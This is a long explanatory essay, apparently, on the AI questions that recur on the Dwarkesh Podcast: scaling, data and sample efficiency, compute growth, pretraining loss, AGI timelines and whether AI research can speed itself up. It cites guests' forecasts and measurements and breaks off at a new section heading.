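# Recurring questions about AI on the Dwarkesh Podcast: scaling, timelines, takeoff and alignment

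## What is the Dwarkesh Podcast, and what does it keep asking about AI?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel hosts long interviews from San Francisco, most of them now about artificial intelligence. Patel moved from India to the United States at age eight and studied computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. In 2020, while still a student, he started the show as The Lunar Society, after an eighteenth-century club in Birmingham whose members included James Watt and Erasmus Darwin. The early guests were mostly academics and authors, and Patel often recorded the interviews from his bedroom, according to *Between Hype and History*, a February 2026 review essay in American Affairs. AI became the main subject after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a few months, Patel had released interviews with OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, venture capitalist Marc Andreessen,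 and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI.

For years this was a precarious living. In *Dwarkesh Podcast Progress Update*, from August 2024, Patel recalled that one of his few hundred listeners gave him $10,000 to keep going for six months after college, and that he then spent two years always about two months away from quitting. By the time of that update, his audience was in the hundreds of thousands. According to Arena's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*, the show grew from tens of thousands of YouTube subscribers at the start of 2024 to one million by late 2025.

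The show stands out mostly for Patel's preparation. In *How I prep for interviews*, Patel (2026) says he spends about a week on each guest. Preparing for a historian takes a long time but is simple, because he can read the books and papers and write down questions as he goes. AI is harder because no textbook covers what the laboratories are doing now. Before interviewing Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), Patel read for days before noticing that he did not understand a basic point. In ordinary deep learning, the training procedure can calculate how each of a network's internal weights contributed to an error. A reward comes from an environment outside the network, so it is far from obvious which weights led to it. To catch gaps like this, he programs the key algorithms himself, and he uses flashcards so that he still knows the material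 a year later.

In interviews, Patel tends to get guests to commit to a claim and then press them on it. He rarely stops to define terms. In a 2024 post, he called pausing to explain things for the audience "annoying and patronizing", though a commenter strongly disagreed. Most recent episodes run between one and three hours, and a few have gone past seven. He publishes transcripts with timestamps and links, which help if the conversation went by too fast. Some of the 2026 episodes are blackboard lectures, for which he also wrote flashcards and practice problems.

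Patel also writes essays. His list of *Essays* runs from a 2022 piece on great scientists' "miracle years" through "Will scaling work?" in December 2023 to several on AI progress in 2025. Patel thinks his AI interviews got far better after he wrote the scaling essay, because he then had a position of his own for guests to attack. He also responds to criticism of the essays. Eleven days after an essay of November 2026 forecast superintelligence by 2030, he and his general manager, Max Farrens, went through readers' criticisms one at a time in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Patel therefore takes part in the argument as well as moderating it, and his questions to a guest often reflect the view he held that month.

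The *Dwarkesh Podcast* has guests from many fields. According to Patel's episode notes, those between March and June 2026 included the mathematician Terence Tao, the Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, the geneticist David Reich and the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode from 2025, Patel says he chooses guests by asking whether he wants to spend one or two weeks reading everything they have written, and that he turns down most of the influential people who ask to come on. His most popular guest is Sarah Paine, a historian whom few people had heard of before he interviewed her. This is a sensible way to make a good show, but it makes the guests an obviously slanted sample of expert opinion, since they are the people Patel found interesting.

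### The questions that recur

The best evidence that Patel keeps asking the same questions is *The Scaling Era* (Stripe Press, 2025), which he wrote with Gavin Leech, the podcast's former head of research. The book arranges excerpts from some twenty interviews under eight headings: scaling, evaluations, the internals of models, safety, inputs, impact, "explosion" and timelines. A passage from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, on why scaling works appears close to one from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on what his laboratory plans to add to scaling. This arrangement is only possible if Patel asked his guests much the same questions in separate interviews.

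Editing may have made the conversations in the book look more orderly than they were, and the book's material stops in November 2024, but later episodes return to the same questions. Patel's most popular posts include an October 2025 interview with the researcher Andrej Karpathy, titled "AGI is still a decade away", and a November 2025 interview with Sutskever on the end of the "age of scaling".

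Scaling comes first because many of the other questions depend on it. Scaling means improving AI models by training them with more compute, data and parameters. Compute is the amount of calculation, often counted in floating-point operations, and parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. In Bankless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, a 2025 interview in which Patel is the guest, he estimates that the compute behind the leading system had grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Nine years of that growth multiplies compute by roughly 260,000, which fits his phrase "hundreds of thousands of times". For most of the period the method was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Researchers found that the model's prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as compute grows, and they call these regularities scaling laws.

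More recently, companies have added reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. The model attempts a math or programming problem, a program checks whether the answer is right, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Patel explains that this could not work until pretrained models were good enough to solve some of the problems unaided, because before that there was nothing to reward. He asks guests whether more training of these kinds will be enough to reach human-level AI, or whether some ability is missing that no amount of compute will supply.

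That leads to timelines, which are forecasts of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work. Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) uses "superintelligence" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Timelines depend partly on scaling because nobody can quadruple compute every year forever. In 2025 Patel expected limits on energy, chip factories and the share of the economy that anyone would spend on training to slow this growth by 2028, or 2030 at the latest. If scaling has not produced AGI by then, timelines lengthen.

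Another recurring question is how fast takeoff would be. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. It would be fast if AI did the research that produces better AI, which then did that research better still. People on the show call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. The opposing view is gradual diffusion, in which AI changes the economy over decades, at the pace of investment and institutions. Which happens depends on the answer to the scaling question, because AI can't take over the research unless today's training methods can produce a good researcher.

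Patel asks economists how AI would affect growth, and in particular whether growth could become explosive, at 30% a year for example. Tyler Cowen, an economist who appears in the book, thinks a fast takeoff would not settle the matter, because he expects bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy to absorb most of the gain. The answer therefore depends on what AI can do outside a computer as well as on how intelligent it becomes.

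Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, including when they cannot check its work. In the notes to *Paul Christiano*, a November 2026 episode, Patel (2026) describes the aim as a superintelligence that "actually does what we ask the way we mean it". The difficulty depends heavily on takeoff, because there is less time to find and fix mistakes if AI research automates itself. In *Noam Brown*, a September 2026 episode, Patel (2026) asks how anyone would know that the models are aligned before starting that process.

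A company or government that wants to slow down to allow more time for work on alignment may not dare to if a rival, such as China, is close behind. A lead of a few months matters much more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. If alignment turns out to be easy, the rivalry matters less for safety, since nobody needs the delay. The book has little on this rivalry, and American Affairs found no discussion in it of export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips abroad. Patel took up the subject in his December 2024 essay "Notes on China" and in the 2026 interview with Huang, where he asked whether Nvidia should be selling AI chips to China at all.

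### Reading the interviews as evidence

The last chapter of *The Scaling Era* collects guests' answers on when AGI will arrive. They range from 2025 to 2040, and some guests declined to answer. According to a footnote to the chapter's title, which Arena noticed, each interviewee uses a different definition of AGI. That more or less rules out averaging the answers or plotting them from most to least optimistic. Two people who answer 2028 and 2038 may expect the same developments and disagree only about which one counts as AGI.

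The meanings of these words have not settled since. In the Christiano episode, superintelligence means AI powerful enough to overthrow the government, whereas Patel's own definition that same month was based on skill. A system might meet either definition first. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a November 2026 conversation between the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for "full automation". These forecasts are consistent because they concern different events, but quoting only one could make Erdil look like an alarmist or a sceptic.

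Conditions are lost just as easily. Patel opened that debate by saying Kokotajlo thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected him, saying his claim was that people will probably lose control of AI in that time unless the companies slow down substantially. If the host can leave out that condition in front of his guest, a headline or clip is even more likely to omit it, so it is better to quote the transcript.

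Many guests work for AI companies or own part of one. Erdil is at Google DeepMind. Christiano had just joined OpenAI's board, although he appeared as a private citizen. Huang was asked about chip sales to China, and his company sells the chips. American Affairs is too generous in crediting Patel with freedom from financial conflicts because no AI laboratory has ever employed him. Patel discloses that he is an angel investor (an early private backer) in MatX, a chip company whose chief executive, Reiner Pope, gave two of the blackboard lectures. The notes containing that disclosure also carry advertising for Google's Gemini and Gemma models and for Cursor, a company that sells AI programming tools. Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sponsored several episodes in August and September 2026, including *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel,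 2026), a panel of people from AI companies.

These financial ties are less reason to distrust the direction of guests' forecasts than one might expect. An employee has some reason to talk up the product, yet in the November debate the Google DeepMind researcher thought an intelligence explosion less likely than his opponent did. Patel says he refuses most would-be sponsors, and he tells listeners about the MatX stake. The money probably has more effect on which topics never come up. TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024) mentions critics who find podcasts of this kind too friendly to technology leaders, and American Affairs, which admires the show, concedes that Patel rarely raises hot-button issues even with founders who are in the news. He questions guests closely about how a training method works, but the show offers little scrutiny of how their companies behave.

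The guests are also not independent of one another or of the host, though this is less visible. In the 2025 question-and-answer episode, Patel told two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, that the podcast's output "just comes from you and a couple other people feeding me ideas", through a group chat and frequent meetings. Both men are friends of his and have been guests. American Affairs describes the wider scene similarly, as a small world in San Francisco where people have worked at the same companies and go to the same parties. When five guests agree that something is coming, they may be repeating one or two opinions that have spread among them. The book also leaves out Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and the critic Gary Marcus, two prominent dissenters who argue that large language models will hit fundamental limits. François Chollet, who created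 the ARC-AGI reasoning test, makes most of the book's sceptical case alone.

When a guest gives a 20% chance, they are stating the odds at which they would bet, without a calculation that someone else could repeat. The figures are imprecise even within one episode. Patel's written notes put Erdil at around 20%, while Erdil in conversation says "maybe" 10 to 20% over three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. If it happens, Kokotajlo will have given it at least two and a half times the probability that Erdil did (50 against 20). If it does not, Erdil will have given that outcome at least 1.6 times the probability that Kokotajlo did (80 against 50). Patel remarks that the gap between the two is not huge, and on these numbers he is right. Either result would be a weak reason to trust one man's next forecast over the other's.

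## Is scaling enough, and why did Patel long doubt it?

Patel thought the question through in *Will scaling work?* (2023), an argument between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic's main worry is that the world does not contain enough text. Extrapolating from the scaling laws, the Skeptic estimates that an AI would need about 10³⁵ FLOPs of training to write a scientific paper that could pass for a person's. The biggest models of 2023 had used about a billionth of that. Efficient training increases parameters and data together, so using that much more compute would also require far more text. As a rule of thumb, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the most efficient mix is about 20 tokens per parameter. At 10³⁵ FLOPs, this works out at about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens. The Skeptic puts the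 shortfall at five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, which implies a usable supply of around 6 trillion tokens. The Skeptic worries that people will hear "five orders of magnitude" as "five times" and assume that a few clever tricks could close the gap.

The obvious solution is synthetic data, text that models generate for their own training. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, improved by playing against itself, but in Go it is always clear who won. The Skeptic says models have no similar way to check whether a new piece of reasoning is right, and that searching through lines of thought would take far more compute than searching through Go moves. The Believer answers that a model only has to succeed occasionally. If it gets one long proof in a hundred right, training can reward that one. The success rate climbs to ten in a hundred and then ninety, and the model can start on harder problems.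 It doesn't have to judge its own work perfectly either, so long as it is better at judging than at writing.

The Skeptic was unmoved, because nobody had yet shown that reinforcement learning could add abilities to a model rather than bring out ones it already had. Patel ended by giving a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was entirely right about language models. So in 2023 he leaned towards believing in scaling, and the doubts he became known for came later and had a different basis.

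The Believer was right about reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss (the error in predicting text). Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. One could argue that this training only drew out abilities the model already had from pretraining, but that does little to help the Skeptic's case if drawing them out can improve a model this much.

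### What guests think language models lack

In his essay, Patel credits the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, along with Sutskever and Amodei, with foreseeing the effects of scale years in advance. In a November 2024 interview, Gwern gave a very general reason to expect scaling to work. On this view, intelligence has no single trick, and a mind is a huge collection of small programs that happen to work. It finds them by search, and more compute allows more search. If Gwern is right, researchers have no missing ingredient to discover. But the argument doesn't establish how much search is enough, or explain why a child seems to need so little.

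Chollet, whom Patel interviewed in June 2024, separates skill from intelligence. A system can become skilled at a task by memorising enough examples, whereas intelligence is how efficiently it learns a task it has never seen. Chollet argued that language models have a lot of skill and very little intelligence, so making them bigger adds stored patterns and raises test scores without making them more adaptable. He designed his ARC puzzles to measure the difference. Each shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but the language models of 2024 were bad at it.

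Two harder versions of the test have come out since. On ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues reported 3% for o3 in May 2025. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in an unfamiliar environment without instructions. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

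ARC has failed as a barrier to systems descended from language models. Chollet's narrower claim is harder to judge. These systems rely heavily on reinforcement learning and on long reasoning before they answer, so their scores don't show that a larger pretrained model would have been enough. Chollet also told Patel that he wanted to see a model solve the puzzles after training only on basic knowledge, without practising on thousands of similar ones. The companies don't disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to tell whether any model has done this.

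In three interviews from the autumn of 2025, guests made related complaints. Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson", an essay that advocates of scaling often cite, but he thinks large language models are the wrong approach. In his view, a model trained to predict text learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and because it has no goal in the world, events never correct it. He wants systems that learn continually by acting and seeing the consequences.

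Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, was less hostile to language models but expected it to take about a decade to make agents that could work like an employee. Existing agents could not retain what they were taught and were unreliable at using a computer. He also thought reinforcement learning was crude because, when a long attempt succeeds, it rewards every step based only on the final result, including the mistakes.

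Sutskever's doubts carry extra weight because he did much to make scaling respectable. He said that models generalise far worse than people, and compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours. He thought a second student who did nearly as well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. Sutskever concluded that the field had to go back to research, and put a system that learns like a person 5 to 20 years away. However, he runs a start-up with much less compute than OpenAI or Google, so he would benefit if ideas mattered more than scale.

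### Learning on the job

Patel reached a similar view from trying to use the models. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he writes that by June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours on tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, and it bothered him that they didn't improve. A human editor notices small failures and gets better over months, while a language model may pick up his preferences within a session but loses them when it ends. The ability it lacks is called continual learning.

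Patel compares instructing a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student tries to play Charlie Parker from the notes alone. Patel says no set of notes would be good enough, yet rewriting the instructions is all a user can do for a model. The comparison fits office work a little less well, because people can write much of it down, and Patel concedes that notes work better in programming. But even in programming, he found that Anthropic's Claude Code would undo a hard-won improvement after compressing the session into a summary, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

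Patel therefore disagreed with Bricken, who had said on the podcast that white-collar work would be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled. Patel thought less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would do a small firm's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. He gave the same odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. For example, after six months an AI video editor would know the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would.

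The tax date is as late as 2028 partly because a model has to work for perhaps two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job right, which makes each round of training slow. There is also much less recorded computer use to train on than there is text on the internet. Even simple ideas take time to put into practice. Training models on checkable math and programming problems sounds straightforward, but two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, the first OpenAI model trained this way.

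In December 2025 he used the argument against people who expected AGI soon. AI labs were paying a supply chain of companies to build environments where models practised tasks such as using a browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel (2025) reasons in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this spending was pointless if the models were about to learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI was not close if they weren't. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model for that. Patel thought the researcher had missed what makes human workers valuable, which is that nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small part of their job and another for the next lab's slides.

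The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a company could expect human-like learners in three years and still pay for Excel training that earns money now. Patel had a better argument against the plan to use reinforcement learning to build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to learn from experience. He found it "super implausible" that an AI without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people had been stuck on for most of a century. (He changed his mind in November 2026, largely because of AI's results in mathematics.) He also noted that reinforcement learning had no public scaling law comparable to the one for pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated from OpenAI's charts that a gain the size of one GPT generation would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Patel expected early versions of continual learning within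 a year and human-level continual learning in another 5 to 10 years.

### How much data a model needs

By June 2026, Patel described the problem as one of sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves per example. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, which fits the upper end of that range, but at 10 trillion tokens the ratio is 50,000.

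A common objection is that evolution did the pretraining for humans. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 or 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. Another objection is that children also see and hear the world. But people who are blind or deaf from birth get far less sensory data and are as intelligent as anyone else.

The most technical objection is that larger models learn more from each example, so a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses might close the gap. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, allows a check. It gives the loss as

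L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the fitted exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. At the most efficient mix, the parameter term is 0.82 times the data term (0.28 divided by 0.34). An infinitely large model would remove the parameter term completely, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 with no increase in loss. Because data enters only to the power 0.28, D could then shrink by a factor of 1.82 raised to the power 1/0.28, or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10, and concludes that people must be on a different curve altogether.

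He is probably right, though the factor of 10 applies only to models trained at the efficient ratio of tokens to parameters. Companies now train smaller models on much more text per parameter, to make them cheap to run. At 100 times the efficient ratio, the same formula gives a saving by a factor of about 200. This still leaves most of the gap, on either estimate of its size.

Patel did not conclude that the laboratories would fail. If a person had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent developer, nobody would pay for the training. An AI company can pay for it because the cost is spread over billions of sessions. In making this point, Patel largely concedes the weak point in his December argument. Inefficient training still matters for work in which new problems come up daily, which Patel said includes software engineering. He said he would bet that demand for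 human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested whether data has mattered this much in the history of pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published model recipe (the architecture and training method) and a public collection of text. They then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because prediction error isn't comparable between models trained on different text. Newer data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under a doubling each year, which is much slower than the growth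 in compute itself.

The result may not carry over to large models. By Patel's 2023 figures, the biggest models of that year had used about ten million times as much compute as the largest in this experiment. Junk in the training data crowds out useful material in a small model, which has little capacity, but a large model has room to spare and can separate the useful material from the junk. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Patel and Han add that the experiment also understates the contribution of model research, because much of that work went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, a problem small runs don't have. They did not test synthetic data, so the Skeptic's question from 2023 is still open in public research.

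### How long compute can keep growing

In a June 2025 essay, Patel described the timeline for AGI as "this decade or bust" because he expected the fourfold yearly growth in training compute to end by 2030. After that, progress would depend on better algorithms, and the chance of AGI arriving in any given year would drop.

Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis and is not related to Dwarkesh Patel, gave figures that can be used to test this in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026). The industry measures computing capacity by the electricity it draws. OpenAI and Anthropic each began 2026 with about 2 gigawatts and will end it with more than 5. The industry's capital spending on AI is a little over $1 trillion in 2026, and he expects about $2 trillion in 2027. He expects the world to add roughly 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70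 in 2028.

If the two companies keep tripling their capacity, their combined total will go from about 12 gigawatts to 36 at the end of 2027 and 108 at the end of 2028. Adding the first 24 gigawatts would take about half of the world's new capacity, as Dylan Patel forecasts. Adding the next 72 would take more than the 70 that the whole world adds that year. Newer chips do three to five times as much per watt, so useful compute will still grow faster than capacity in gigawatts. But the companies can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips once they have nearly all of them, and on these figures they would reach that limit in 2028.

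Dwarkesh Patel and his guest Dylan Patel disagreed about how quickly more money could increase the supply of chips. Dwarkesh calculated that $6 billion spent on chip factories leads to over $1 trillion of AI revenue within five years, and found it hard to believe that nobody would pay for more. Dylan accepted the logic but thought the supply chain reacts too slowly. The most advanced chips require lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which need mirrors from Carl Zeiss. He still expects only about 100 of the machines in 2030.

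The same interview gives another reason to doubt Patel's pessimism. In December 2025 he expected AI models to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and treated low revenue as evidence that they were not very capable. Dylan Patel expects the laboratories to earn that much in 2027.

### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining loss for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes the measure as a basis for shared safety limits. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026).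 These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was little better on this measure. So Patel's guests were right about OpenAI when they said in 2025 that pretraining had stalled, but wrong if they thought it would stay that way.

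Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, because the test text comes from OpenAI's own code and newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov's results in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* ease this concern somewhat. He found that in 19 openly available models, it made little difference whether the test text was code or web pages. He also found that models with the same pretraining loss still improved over time, by 6.9 points a year on a broad capability index, compared with 13.3 for the best open models, so about half of recent progress in these models came from something other than better pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishes a falling curve for Anthropic but likewise cautions that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

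The break may also have a mundane cause. Commenting on METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model of about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated human research and then used the compute it previously couldn't use, the loss would drop steeply for a few months without research having sped up. This fits the long flat stretch before the break. It might also help explain why broad capability indexes show no break, although another reason, suggested by METR, is that models differ in how well they use extra output, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

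Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would help separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods. OpenAI has not published that chart. If gw is right, the losses should fall more slowly once the company has worked through its backlog. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental pretraining advances could conceivably come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

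## Will AI research speed itself up, and why did Patel change his mind?

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible. He still doubted that models learn well from experience, but he had come to think that AI could automate AI research without that ability, and that the automated researchers would then work out how to give it to models.

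### The feedback loop

The fastest version of this idea is called a software-only intelligence explosion, or a software-only singularity. As Erdil explained to Patel, it assumes that compute stays fixed and that the supply of data not generated by models stays roughly fixed. AI systems find ways to use the same chips more efficiently, so the chips can run more or better automated researchers, who then find further improvements.

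Whether the process speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose AI does all the research, so that effort per month grows in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but the AI researchers work twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

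With r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the second takes a little over four and the third takes three. Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take 20 months. If r stayed at 2, there would be infinitely many doublings in under 21 months, so r would have to fall at some point. At r = 1, the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down, every doubling takes six months and ten take five years. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and ten take more than 500 years.

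The model leaves out the experiments researchers need to test their ideas, which take compute, and the loop assumes a fixed stock of chips. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product, doubling labour alone gives only half a doubling of effort. An r of 2 then behaves like an r of 1, and progress doesn't accelerate. In April 2025, Patel countered this objection in a conversation with two sceptical guests, saying that more efficient training lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. This helps less if the important experiments are the largest ones a laboratory can run, because those use all its chips however efficient the software is.

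### Three years or three decades

The researcher Carl Shulman argued for a high r on the podcast in June 2023. He drew on an economics paper which found that keeping up with Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers doubled just over four times while chip density doubled about twenty times, so r comes to nearly 5. But this calculation attributes all the progress to researchers, and chipmakers also spent far more on equipment over those decades. A year later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said he expected AGI around 2027, followed by millions of automated researchers who would make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year.

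In April 2025, Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander presented a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over programming and then research, and reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027. Patel wrote in the notes to that episode, *AI 2027*, that he came in sceptical.

Later that month he interviewed Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work (Patel is an investor). Erdil said an AI able to do everything a remote worker does would arrive around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it a few years sooner. Over roughly a decade, training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI had gained about one major ability, such as playing complex games or using language well, for every three orders of magnitude. Besiroglu thought compute could grow by another three or four before the spending took a sizeable share of world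 output. At the old rate, that would add about one more ability, and he suggested that several were still missing, including staying coherent over long tasks and acting autonomously. The count depends heavily on what counts as one ability, so I would not put much weight on the date.

Their general argument is stronger. Besiroglu compared talking about an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did the changes in farming, transport, finance and law that happened alongside them. He thought AI progress also depends on several things developing together. Reasoning models required trillions of tokens, hardware and cheap ways of running models that nobody had in 2015, even though they look easy now.

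Besiroglu also doubted that researchers could make up for a lack of chips. Estimates of r from past software were ambiguous, and many of the best recent ideas, including the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), were about using more compute effectively. Patel answered with a survey by Kokotajlo, in which AI researchers said they would make about a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their compute. By that estimate, if AI made researchers 30 times as fast on the same chips, progress would still be ten times as fast. Erdil replied that one researcher can get by on little compute by borrowing discoveries from others who have more, and that nobody has tested such a cut on a whole industry.

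Besiroglu said the chance of a software-only singularity would be "quite high" if AGI arrived in 2027. Compute would have had little time to grow by then, so most of the progress must have come from better software. The two men's doubts about takeoff therefore rested partly on their doubts about short timelines, and faster progress than they expected should weaken both.

### What the laboratories have measured

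Patel opens his November essay with evidence that progress has already sped up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and concluded that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The central estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

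METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check either claim.

Doubling the overall rate of AI progress would take a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If the two had been growing equally fast and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to triple for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for two to three times. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine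 times. Cotra settles on about tenfold because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase.

These figures depend on the assumption about experiments. If the researchers in Kokotajlo's survey are right, compute matters less, and labour would have to increase only about three to five times, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with another figure Patel cites, that Claude "leads" just over 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. If that work took people no time, research and development overall would be only 1.35 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would also have to make people more than seven times as fast at everything else. But the 26% figure is from August, up from under 1% in February.

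Patel's OpenAI figure is weaker evidence because it measures how much researchers use AI, not how much more they discover. Among the heaviest 10% of AI users on OpenAI's research staff, daily use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 during the summer.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration in Google DeepMind's own AI research. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved. Less than two months later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The two statements may not conflict, because AI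 can do all of that without making the whole process much faster.

If the loop is running, the rate of progress will keep rising. Even a reliable figure of two would not show this, because a one-off improvement in tools could double the rate and leave it there. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a continued rise, but one year of data can't show that it will happen.

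### Is AI research like mathematics?

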